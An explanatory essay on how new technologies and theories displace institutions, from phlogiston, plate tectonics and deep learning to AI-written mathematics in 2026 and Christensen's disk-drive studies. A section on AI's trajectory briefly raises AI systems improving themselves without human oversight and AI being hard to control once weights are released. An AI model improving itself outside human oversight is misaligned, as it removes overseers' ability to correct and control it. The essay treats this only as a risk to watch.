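# Technologies that displaced established institutions, and what they predict about AI

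## What it means for a technology to displace an institution

New technologies have displaced leading firms, skilled trades and established ways of organising work, and new scientific theories have displaced older ones. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often start from these cases, but they can draw opposite lessons from the same one. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025), for example, first presents electricity as the model of a technology that societies absorb gradually, through steady progress and regulation. It later groups electricity with mechanisation as part of an upheaval that displaces workers before most people benefit. Both accounts can be true, because the first is about how quickly a technology spreads and the second is about who is harmed by the change.

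### The basic terms

An *institution* here means a lasting, organised way of doing something, with its own rules, roles and standards. Hand-loom weaving in nineteenth-century Manchester was one, and scientific fields, firms and churches also qualify. The definition is close to what the economists Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, call "social technologies", the norms, beliefs and practices that shape how a group does things. Their example is an eighteenth-century warship, whose quality depended on its design and also on how the yard divided the work, matched people to tasks by skill and coordinated them.

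*Displacement* is the loss of an institution's central role to a rival that rests on a new technology or theory. An institution can lose this role long before it disappears. Mechanised weaving displaced the hand loom, but *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) recounts that many Manchester weavers kept working, for eighteen hours a day and collapsing wages. The "displacement effect" in economics is narrower. Machines take over particular tasks, employers shed labour, and workers' share of national income falls. A bank could automate half its tasks in this way without losing its central role.

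The *incumbent* is the firm or institution that leads when a new technology or method arrives. For example, neighbourhood shopkeepers were the incumbents when department stores and mail-order houses appeared (Schumpeter, *Creative Destruction*, 1950).

A *general-purpose technology* is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. The usual examples are steam power, electricity and computing, and Kishtainy thinks AI will probably join them.

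*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through its possible users, as distinct from its invention. Britain had steam engines in the late eighteenth century, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whom Kishtainy cites, found that the productivity gains came only after 1830, because the industries that first used steam were a small part of the economy. Diffusion also lags behind invention because technologies are hard to copy. Dosi and Nelson compare a technology to a recipe, and a written recipe leaves out much of what a good cook knows. A firm with a full description of a rival's process may still need years of costly practice to make it work.

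### Theories, products and ways of working

The word "displacement" covers events that have little in common. When one scientific theory replaces another, as when chemists gave up phlogiston for oxygen, specialists in the field decide by arguing over experiments and explanations, and customers have no say.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter made *creative destruction* the standard name for displacement in markets, though the page *Creative Destruction* on Libertarianism.org credits the term first to the German sociologist Werner Sombart. Schumpeter meant the process by which capitalism keeps destroying its own economic structure from within and building another. His examples include the changes from the water wheel to the power plant and from the mail coach to the aeroplane. Most economists of his day studied price competition between similar firms. Schumpeter thought competition from new goods,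 new technologies, new sources of supply and new types of organisation mattered more. It threatened the existence of established firms, while ordinary competition only reduced their profits. It also affected firms before it arrived, since a businessman with no visible rival still had to behave as if one might appear.

Schumpeter's creative destruction includes new forms of organisation as well as new products. The supermarket, for example, sold much the same food as earlier shops but was run differently. Schumpeter also insisted that one can judge the process only over decades or centuries, because its elements take so long to show their effects. If he was right, early evidence of AI's effect on any one industry proves little either way.

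A technology can also change how an institution works without a rival taking its place. About a century ago, many manufacturers survived as firms but reorganised around standardised tasks and the assembly line, changes that historians call Taylorism and Fordism. Dosi and Nelson treat these as changes in the "ways of doing things" inside firms, which then altered how much machinery the firms used per worker. Makrehchi expects something similar from most uses of AI, with tasks passing to machines, and jobs regrouping around judgement, oversight and systems integration. Whether that counts as displacement depends on how one defines the institution, since an accountancy firm may prosper while bookkeeping disappears within it as an occupation.

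### How "paradigm" moved from science to engineering

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used *paradigm* for the shared theories, methods and model solutions that define normal work in a scientific field. Ron Johnston, who studied technology policy, applied the word to technology in 1972, and Dosi (1982) brought it into economics in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*. Economists then explained innovation mainly by what buyers wanted or by what science had made possible. Dosi objected that the first account reduced technical progress to a choice among existing options and that the second ignored economic factors. Von Tunzelmann, Malerba and colleagues (2008), in *Technological paradigms*, credit his concept with helping to explain what each account gets right and wrong.

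Dosi defines a *technological paradigm* as a model for solving selected technical problems, using selected scientific principles, materials and devices. The paradigm determines which problems engineers think deserve attention and what they count as an improvement. Dosi and Nelson give the example of electronic components. Engineers who worked with thermionic valves, the glass tubes inside early radios and computers, worried about heat loss, vacuum quality, size and reliability. Once solid-state components such as the transistor arrived, heat loss mattered less, miniaturisation became very important, and much of what valve engineers knew no longer applied.

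Within a paradigm, improvement tends to follow what Dosi called a *technological trajectory*: many engineers in competing firms push the same few measures in roughly the same direction for years. Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, regard Moore's law, the steady exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip, as the best-known case among many. Costs often follow a regular path too. The usual formula is

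p = αX^β

where p is the cost of one unit, X is the number of units produced so far, and α and β are constants that differ from one technology to another. When costs are falling β is negative. With β at −0.32, for instance, each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by about a fifth.

Dosi and Nelson call every advance along a trajectory "normal", however large or fast, and reserve "radical" for innovations that come with a change of paradigm. Decades of exponential growth in chip density therefore count as normal progress. This suggests that rapid improvement alone is not a sign that an institution is about to be displaced. A modest-looking device that changes which problems matter may be a better sign. They add that engineers can often see where a technology is heading, but have made systematic errors in estimating development costs, future demand and profit.

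Kuhn's term "paradigm" lost some of its meaning when it was applied to technology. Kuhn had used it in two main senses. One was the whole set of commitments that a scientific community shares. The other, which he regarded as the original part of his idea, was the *exemplar*, a concrete solved problem from which scientists learn how to attack new ones. *Technological Paradigms Revisited* (Peine, 2006) finds that Johnston, Dosi and others who borrowed the term mentioned exemplary machines but built their definitions around shared principles. They explained what engineers believe well, but said less about how engineers learn those beliefs from a particular artefact.

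Peine's remedy is to define a paradigm by its *dominant design*, the standard form on which an industry settles, such as the familiar layout of a large passenger aircraft. This is more faithful to Kuhn, but it excludes pharmaceuticals, which Dosi and Nelson's looser definition can include. They point out that drug research has shared knowledge and search methods but no dominant design, since two drugs for the same disease may have quite different molecules. Peine accepts narrow limits, applying the concept only to fairly simple technologies that do not depend closely on new science, and only where users have little influence over the design. AI probably meets neither condition, which is a reason to treat talk of "paradigm shifts" in AI as a loose comparison.

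### Four predictions inside "AI's trajectory"

In debates about AI, people now use "trajectory" in senses far from Dosi's. They may be predicting how fast AI's capabilities will grow, how fast people will adopt it, which institutions will lose their role, or whether people will keep control of it. A past case can be good evidence for one of these predictions without being evidence for the others.

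| Prediction | A past case that bears on it | What the case leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How fast capabilities grow | Chip density under Moore's law | Which trades and firms would lose to the computer |
| How fast people adopt the technology | Steam power, with its gains after 1830 | How good the engines could eventually become |
| Which institutions lose their role | Hand-loom weaving | Whether trades with other skills would follow |
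| Whether people keep control | Nuclear weapons under deterrence and treaties | What happens when copying is cheap |

The nuclear case shows why comparing AI with earlier technologies requires care. Makrehchi uses it because nuclear weapons threatened civilisation as a whole, yet ordinary life continued under deterrence and treaties. Makrehchi also notes that fission needs rare materials and large installations, whereas an AI model spreads easily once someone releases its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Nuclear weapons were controllable partly because they were hard to make, so anyone who cites them as reassurance about AI has to explain what else would make AI controllable.

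One prediction about AI can come true quickly without the others doing so. AI systems could improve quickly while hospitals and courts took decades to change their procedures. Most institutions could survive rapid adoption if the people inside them worked with the new tools. A profession could also lose its central role while governments and firms kept the technology under control.

Makrehchi's tests for whether AI still follows the familiar pattern mix these matters together. Two concern capability growth: whether simple trends still predict how well models perform, and whether computing power, energy and data still limit them. The third, whether audits and incident reports reduce harm, concerns control. The fourth is whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves without human oversight, which would affect both growth and control. The last is whether labour markets, schools and the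 law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. This test concerns speed, and a lawyer or a teacher could not use it to tell whether their own institution was at risk.

The main views of AI differ partly in which of these predictions they focus on. One view is that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, because organisations must rearrange their work before they benefit from a general-purpose technology. Another is that AI will break the historical pattern, because machines that can do intellectual work may also speed up their own development. Makrehchi draws on both, and expects existing institutions to manage AI's typical effects while its worst risks may have no precedent. A further view is that past cases cannot settle the question, because the forecast depends so heavily on which cases one chooses.

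## How scientific communities give up a paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on *normal science*, in which they take a paradigm for granted and use it to solve puzzles. They usually set aside results that do not fit, which Kuhn called *anomalies*, or adjust the theory around them. When serious anomalies persist, the field enters a *crisis*, and specialists try out competing versions of the theory. A rival paradigm then attracts followers, and the community moves over to it in a process Kuhn called *conversion*.

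### Phlogiston and oxygen

In the mid-eighteenth century, most chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that Georg Ernst Stahl and his followers thought every combustible body contained. In their theory, a log gave off phlogiston as it burned, and so did a metal when heated into a powder called a *calx* (now called an oxide). Heating the calx with charcoal, which they thought was rich in phlogiston, restored the metal. The theory also explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar, since the air could absorb only so much phlogiston. Normal science meant extending such explanations to more substances.

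The anomaly in phlogiston theory was that metals grow heavier when they turn to calx, even though they were supposed to lose phlogiston. Chemists had known of such cases for more than a century without much concern, because few of them treated weight as the measure of how much matter a body held. Kuhn argues that they gradually came to do so as they absorbed Newton's physics, while better balances let them find more and more examples. Some defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, and others thought that something else entered the metal as the phlogiston left. Kuhn remarks that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases, which he takes as a symptom of crisis.

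Antoine Lavoisier found in 1772 that sulphur and phosphorus also gained weight when they burned, and concluded that they took something in from the air. Two years later the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned with unusual vigour. Priestley decided that it was ordinary air with very little phlogiston in it, so it could absorb more. Lavoisier repeated the experiment, and by 1777 he was treating the gas as a separate component of the atmosphere. He later named it oxygen and explained burning as combination with it.

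French chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory one at a time, Claude-Louis Berthollet in 1785 and Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau by 1787. In 1787 both men helped Lavoisier publish a new system of chemical names that left out phlogiston. Richard Kirwan, who had written a well-known defence of phlogiston, gave it up in 1791. Priestley published another defence in 1800 and died four years later, still unconvinced.

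### Why the evidence did not settle the matter alone

Priestley resisted Lavoisier's theory even though he had done some of the decisive experiments himself. Kuhn attributed such resistance to *incommensurability*, a term from geometry for two lengths that have no common unit. He argued that supporters of rival paradigms similarly lack a common measure. They disagree about which problems matter. Phlogiston explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, since every metal was thought to contain it. Lavoisier's theory didn't explain this, but it explained the weights far better. The two sides also attach different meanings to their words. Priestley's name for oxygen, "dephlogisticated air", makes sense only to someone who already accepts phlogiston.

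Kuhn thought evidence mattered but could not force a change of paradigm by itself, because every theory has anomalies, its supporters can usually adjust it, and a new theory often begins with fewer solved problems than the old one. Priestley found an anomaly in Lavoisier's oxygen theory. When he heated iron scale, an oxide, with charcoal, he obtained an inflammable gas. Lavoisier's followers thought this kind of gas was hydrogen, yet neither ingredient contained any. The gas was carbon monoxide, which chemists did not identify until about 1801. Chemists who adopted the oxygen theory in the 1780s were therefore betting on what it would later explain. Kuhn thought Priestley was unreasonable to resist for so long, but could find no point at which his resistance became unscientific.

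The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this turned scientific change into mob psychology. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he proposed a way to judge rivals. A *research programme* has a hard core of claims that its members will not give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they alter when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if those alterations predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if they only accommodate known facts. Giving phlogiston negative weight is a good example of a degenerating move. Lavoisier, by contrast, argued that water was a compound, and then split it by passing steam over hot iron. Alan Musgrave applied the test in *Why Did Oxygen Supplant Phlogiston?* (1976) and concluded that oxygen was clearly the better programme by 1785, about when the conversions began.

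Kuhn replied in *Reflections on My Critics* (1970) that Lakatos had renamed Kuhn's ideas, since the hard core resembles a paradigm and degeneration resembles a crisis. He also pointed out that Lakatos set no limit on how long a programme might degenerate before a scientist should leave it. That is a strong objection if Lakatos's test is meant to guide scientists at the time, but a weaker one against Musgrave, who needs the test only to explain why most chemists gave up phlogiston when they did. Hasok Chang, in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), rejects even that explanation and argues that they gave it up too early.

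Larry Laudan attacked a different part of Kuhn's account in *Science and Values* (1984). Kuhn had described a paradigm's theories, methods and aims as changing together, which leaves no fixed standard for judging the change. Laudan argued that they usually change separately, so scientists can use the parts they still share to assess the part in dispute. The history of phlogiston supports him. By Kuhn's own account, chemists had begun to care about weight before Lavoisier had a theory, so many of them could judge his theory by a standard they already held.

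Kuhn had already answered the general charge of irrationality in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). He wrote that scientists on both sides want theories that are accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful, but differ over how to apply these values and how to rank them when they conflict. Kuhn thought this disagreement useful, because a community that always agreed would either abandon every theory at its first setback or never try a new one. Laudan replied that scientists can still use vague standards to choose between two particular rivals, even if those standards could not identify the best of all possible theories. Kuhn also narrowed his idea of incommensurability. By 1983 he was applying it to small groups of terms that scientists learn together, and he held that both sides shared most of their language.

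### What instruments contributed

Most of Kuhn's cases are new theories, from Copernicus to Einstein. Forecasts about AI concern a new technology, so his cases support them only indirectly. Plate tectonics is a better example of how equipment can affect a scientific dispute.

Alfred Wegener argued from 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, citing matching coastlines, rocks and fossils. Most geologists rejected the idea, and many complained that no known force could push continents through the ocean floor. Naomi Oreskes writes in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that American geologists also disliked his way of arguing, which seemed to them to start from the conclusion. In Kuhn's terms, a rival paradigm was available for half a century without most geologists accepting it.

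The evidence that changed their minds came from the sea floor. Marie Tharp and Bruce Heezen used depth soundings in the 1950s to map a rift running along the mid-Atlantic ridge. Survey ships also towed magnetometers, instruments that engineers had developed in wartime to find submarines, and recorded stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism in the rock. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed in 1963 that molten rock rises at a ridge, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and then moves outwards on both sides. Since the field reverses from time to time, the stripes should be symmetrical about the ridge. Their spacing should also give the speed at which the floor moves:

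v = d / t

where d is the distance from the ridge to the edge of a stripe and t is the age of the matching reversal, which geologists had dated from lava on land. An edge 30 kilometres from the ridge and a reversal 0.7 million years old would imply about 4 centimetres a year.

In 1966 a magnetic profile from the research ship *Eltanin* showed almost perfect symmetry across a ridge in the South Pacific. Xavier Le Pichon, who had just written a thesis against sea-floor spreading, changed his mind and in 1968 published a model of how the plates move across the globe. Most of the profession followed within a few years. Harold Jeffreys, a leading British geophysicist, still rejected continental drift when he died in 1989.

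The change probably went so fast because the surveys let geologists test a claim they could previously only argue about. The historian Peter Galison argues in *Image and Logic* (1997) that theories, experiments and instruments have separate histories and seldom change at the same moment. That fits plate tectonics better than Kuhn's picture of a whole paradigm giving way at once. But the magnetometer helped displace a theory and left geologists and their departments in place, whereas a forecast that AI will displace a profession is about the institution.

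### Do old scientists convert, or die?

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his *Scientific Autobiography* (1949) that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Kuhn quoted the remark with some sympathy. If Planck was right, improving a technology could not win over resistant experts any sooner, and displacement would take about a generation.

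*Planck's Principle* (David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, 1978) tested whether older scientists are slower to accept new theories. It examined 67 British scientists who were adults when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 and were still alive ten years later. Those who had not accepted evolution by 1869 were older on average than those who had. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted the theory, and among those who did accept it, older scientists had been about as quick as younger ones. The sample favours people prominent enough to leave a record of their views. The study also covers only acceptance of evolution, and many scientists who accepted evolution doubted that natural selection was its main cause.

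*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a field when a star scientist dies. From nearly 13,000 elite life scientists in the United States, the study identified 452 who had died while still active in research, and compared their narrow fields with similar fields whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's collaborators published much less in the field. The number of papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6% on average, and these papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Most of the newcomers were outsiders who drew on different earlier work. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because they were reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. The stars had seldom blocked them through control of grants or journals.

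Together, the two studies are evidence against Planck's view that scientists rarely change their minds, since most of Darwin's contemporaries in the sample could. They partly support him on access, because a dominant figure can still slow a field down by discouraging other people from entering it. That effect is modest, though, and a rise in papers by outsiders is much less than a change of paradigm.

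### Neural networks after 2012

AI research also changed methods. From the 1950s many researchers built *symbolic* systems, in which people write down facts and rules for a program to follow. Others worked on neural networks, which adjust millions of numerical connections until their outputs match a set of examples. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, which required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and theirs got all five wrong on 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

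Learning from examples replaced hand-written rules first and hand-designed features later, though people often describe both changes as the defeat of hand-written rules. Speech recognition and machine translation had largely moved from rules to statistical learning by the 1990s. The losing entries in the 2012 ImageNet competition also learned from examples, but their designers wrote the *features* by hand. These were the procedures for picking out edges and textures before any learning began. The winning network learned its features as well, so expertise that people had built up over years of designing them lost much of its value.

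Researchers converted quickly, including established ones. Jitendra Malik of Berkeley had been a prominent sceptic, but by 2014 he and three colleagues had used a similar network to beat the previous best score for locating objects in photographs by more than 30%. Andrew Zisserman's group at Oxford, experts in the older methods, took second place in the 2014 ImageNet classification contest with a neural network. Douglas Lenat did not convert. He began Cyc, a vast hand-written store of common-sense knowledge, in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods.

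This episode fits one of Kuhn's senses of "paradigm shift", because the 2012 network became an exemplar, a solved problem that thousands of researchers copied and varied. The rest of his account fits less well. Computer vision was not in crisis, since the winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. The two sides were not incommensurable either, because both accepted the same score on the same pictures. Neural networks were a decades-old idea, but labelled photographs and fast graphics chips had become much easier to get. In that respect 2012 looks more like the case of the sea-floor surveys than that of phlogiston.

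### Machine-written mathematics in 2026

Hand-written rules are still important in mathematics, where they are used to check what neural networks produce. A mathematician or an AI model can write an argument in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel rejects any step that does not follow. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes this kind of checking as an older and more literal style of computing than modern AI.

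On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to a Retraction Watch count reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs formalised in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but worries about the majority that nobody has formalised. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

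A Lean proof still needs checking. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four checks proposed by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London: whether the formal statement matches the real problem, whether the code runs, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. None of these checks covers the written paper that may accompany the code, which can be wrong even when the Lean proof is sound. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot an incorrect proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors and returned a valid proof, although the written argument was still wrong.

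They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In one place, the written proof controls a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five and uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

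The hardest test came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof a day later. They ran several independently written checkers in case one had a bug, and used comparison tools to confirm that the theorem matched the definition already in Mathlib. This answers the complaint in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026) that no outsider had checked the statement. The complaint still holds for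 a second Navier–Stokes proof that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced the same day.

Much of this looks like normal science at great speed. The best-known problems are ones that mathematicians had already chosen. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so accepting it requires no new rule of reasoning. Computer checking also has a precedent. The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, but could not certify all of it. Hales then turned to a proof assistant.

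But acceptance without understanding has become far more common. A day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently nobody yet understood almost any of its proofs, including one of a central conjecture in his own field. On 10 November, five physicists endorsed OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. They had checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

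Mathematicians disagree about whether this is good enough. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of Chicago defended Alpöge and said that work on the hypothesis could now begin. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% sure that the proof was correct, but said that people had wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

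Kuhn's idea of the exemplar helps to explain what Maynard is missing, because nobody can learn from a solution that nobody can follow. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a contrast drawn by Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney. In July Alpöge used AI to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. Specialists understood it quickly and saw that they had been approaching the problem wrongly. A month later, AI made a huge advance on Hadamard matrices, grids of 1s and −1s with special properties, but left no clue to how it had done so. The Jacobian result can change how mathematicians work, which the Hadamard result has not yet done, though it adds to what they know.

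Machine-written proofs have not yet changed the logical standard for a theorem. They have separated certifying a result from understanding it, which mathematicians used to do together, and the profession is starting to reward understanding more. The mathematician Terence Tao wants his colleagues to value "digesting" proofs, by simplifying them and connecting them to other work. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026) reports that many mathematicians would reorganise doctoral training along those lines. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that students at Caltech planned a contest in which teams would use AI to try to solve open problems. After several thousand people signed a letter of protest, the organisers changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results.

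The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the institute cannot award the prize before late 2028.

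## How established firms lose to a new technology

Even firms that look well run can lose their customers and have to close, whereas geologists who accepted plate tectonics kept their jobs. To find out why such firms fail, Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School studied the makers of hard disk drives, which store a computer's data on spinning magnetic disks. He chose that industry because it changed fast enough to repeat the pattern several times. Seventeen firms made the drives in 1976, and by 1995 all of their drive businesses except IBM's had failed or been bought. Another 129 firms entered the industry in that time, and 109 of them also failed.

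Christensen (1997) found in *The Innovator's Dilemma* that established disk drive makers led the hardest technical changes but lost their lead over a much easier one, making the drives smaller. The hard changes included a new kind of recording head that cost IBM and its main rivals more than $100 million each to develop. Christensen had first guessed that technology simply moved too fast for the leaders, but he rejected that explanation after checking the specifications of every drive introduced between 1975 and 1994.

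### Christensen's mechanism

Christensen calls an innovation *sustaining* if it gives a firm's existing customers more of what they already want, however radical the engineering. A *disruptive innovation* starts out worse by mainstream standards, sells to neglected customers and improves until it takes the main market. His figures for 1981 show how unpromising one can look at first:

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
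|---|---|---|
| Main buyers | Minicomputer makers | Desktop computer makers |
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

Minicomputers were office machines about the size of a desk. Their makers wanted capacity and speed, so they had no reason to buy the smaller disk drive. Makers of desktop computers, which were just appearing, needed a small, cheap drive and accepted its lower capacity and speed.

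The capacity of new 5.25-inch drives then rose by about 50% a year, while the storage a typical desktop computer needed rose by about 25%. The drives soon held more than desktop users wanted, and eventually enough for minicomputers. By 1985 only half of the firms that made 8-inch drives had introduced a 5.25-inch model. Of the four leading 8-inch makers, only Micropolis became a significant maker of the smaller drives.

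Seagate, which had introduced the 5.25-inch drive in 1980, shows how careful managers can make this mistake. By early 1985 its engineers had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive. The marketing staff showed them to the firm's main customers, including IBM, who wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next desktop machines. The prototype held 20 and cost more per megabyte. Seagate cut its sales forecast and cancelled the project, reasoning that its engineers would bring in more money by improving the larger drive. Two years later Conner Peripherals, a spin-off from Seagate and another drive maker, began selling 3.5-inch drives, mostly for portable computers, and took in $113 million in its first year. Seagate had correctly judged what its customers wanted, but the buyers of the new drive were not yet among them.

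*What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) explains why entrants do not stay at the bottom of the market. At first they can charge a little less than the incumbent and still make a good profit. Once the incumbent leaves that part of the market, they have only one another to undercut, and the survivors have to move up to find better margins. In their account, entrants start either from a *low-end foothold*, selling to customers who would accept something simpler and cheaper than the incumbent's product, or from a *new-market foothold*, selling to people who had not bought such a product before. Xerox, for example, sold large photocopiers to corporations, so school librarians made do with carbon paper until cheaper personal copiers appeared in the late 1970s.

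### How long the entrant takes to catch up

Suppose a new product meets 20% of what a mainstream customer needs. It improves by 50% a year, and the customer's needs grow by 20% a year. The product catches up after t years, when

0.2 × 1.5^t = 1.2^t

which gives

t = ln 5 / (ln 1.5 − ln 1.2) ≈ 7.2 years

After five years the product would still meet only 61% of the customer's needs, so an incumbent could honestly dismiss it two years before losing the market. The time it takes to catch up also depends heavily on how fast those needs grow. At 30% a year, the product would take about 11 years, and at 50% it would never catch up.

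The formula describes a typical customer, and less demanding customers switch sooner. In 1980 the largest 8-inch drives held 40 megabytes, while makers of mainframes, the biggest business computers, wanted at least 300. Christensen estimates that capacity grew by over 40% a year and mainframe needs by 15%. At those rates, the formula gives a date of around 1990 for 8-inch drives to meet mainframe makers' needs, but the drives were already entering the cheaper mainframes by the mid-1980s.

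### Two other explanations

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark had proposed a different cause of failure in *Architectural Innovation* (1990). They studied the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and distinguished engineers' knowledge of a product's parts from their knowledge of how the parts work together. An *architectural innovation* keeps most of the parts but changes their arrangement. An experienced firm can lose to one because it has built its departments and habits of communication around the old arrangement, and its engineers no longer notice their assumptions.

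Kasper Instruments, for example, led the market for machines in which the mask, a plate carrying the circuit pattern, touched the wafer. The next generation of machines left a tiny gap between the two. Kasper's engineers treated the gap as one more feature and did not rethink how the rest of the machine should work with it. When Canon brought out a much better version, they examined it and concluded that it was a copy of their own machine.

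Henderson and Clark's account fits Christensen's evidence poorly, even though smaller disk drives were architectural innovations too. When makers of 14-inch drives finally launched 8-inch models, these performed as well as the entrants' drives. Established firms also moved easily to the 2.5-inch drive, whose buyers were already their customers. Henderson and Clark may well be right about circuit-printing machines, but the drive makers seem to have known how to build the new product and chosen not to.

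Fear of *cannibalisation*, the economists' term for undercutting one's own product, could explain that choice. Suppose a new drive would earn $10 million for whichever firm launched it, but would take $6 million from the incumbent's sales of the old drive. An entrant would gain the full $10 million, while the incumbent would gain only $4 million and so has less reason to hurry. But if an entrant is going to launch the drive anyway, the incumbent will lose the $6 million either way and may do better to move first.

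Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) measured these forces in the disk-drive industry between 1981 and 1998. The method, described in Igami's 2013 draft, uses prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between old and new drives, and what each type of firm had to spend to launch a new one. In the model, firms decide each year whether to enter, leave, carry on with the old drive or introduce the new one. Igami then reran the model with each incentive removed in turn. In the published results, cannibalisation accounts for at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. It outweighed both the incumbents' wish to move first and their substantial cost advantage over entrants.

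That cost advantage is further evidence against the idea that incumbents lacked skill. The result is harder to use against Christensen, because Igami's model assumes that managers foresee how the industry will develop, and Christensen argues that they did not. Christensen also thinks the fear of cannibalisation is often mistaken at the start. Seagate had few sales in portable computers to lose in 1985. By the time it launched its 3.5-inch drive in 1988, it was selling mainly to existing desktop customers, so the new drive did replace the old one.

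The two explanations lead to different advice. Christensen and his co-authors advise a threatened firm to set up a separate division that can pursue customers the main business would ignore. This should help if managers listen only to existing customers, but it helps less if the problem is cannibalisation, because the parent company still loses the old profits.

### Asking experts about 77 cases

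Christensen went on to apply his theory to industries as different as steel, motorcycles and higher education. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested how well the theory fitted the 77 examples in his first two books on the subject. They interviewed at least one expert on each example, 82 in total according to King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017) and 79 according to the journal's follow-up. They did not mention disruption until the end of each interview. If experts on the same case disagreed, they counted the answer that favoured Christensen.

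The experts thought that incumbents had been steadily improving their products in 53 cases, and had "overshot", giving customers more than they needed, in 17. They found that incumbents could have responded but didn't in 47 cases, and agreed that incumbents had floundered, meaning they lost a large share of the market, in 48. Only seven cases, or 9%, met all four conditions, including Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks.

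Some of the mismatches are obvious once an industry expert points them out. Large meatpackers with refrigerated railway wagons replaced local slaughterhouses, but the local butchers had used much the same tools for decades, so they had not been steadily improving. A medical expert asked what overshoot would even mean in surgery: "too little risk of death?" American law schools could not freely expand online teaching because the American Bar Association limits how much of it an accredited school may offer. King and Baatartogtokh found simpler explanations for many cases. In at least 40% of them, changes such as the spread of the railways had made large-scale production cheaper, so the market supported fewer firms. In at least 30%, so many newcomers entered the market that some were likely to beat the few incumbents.

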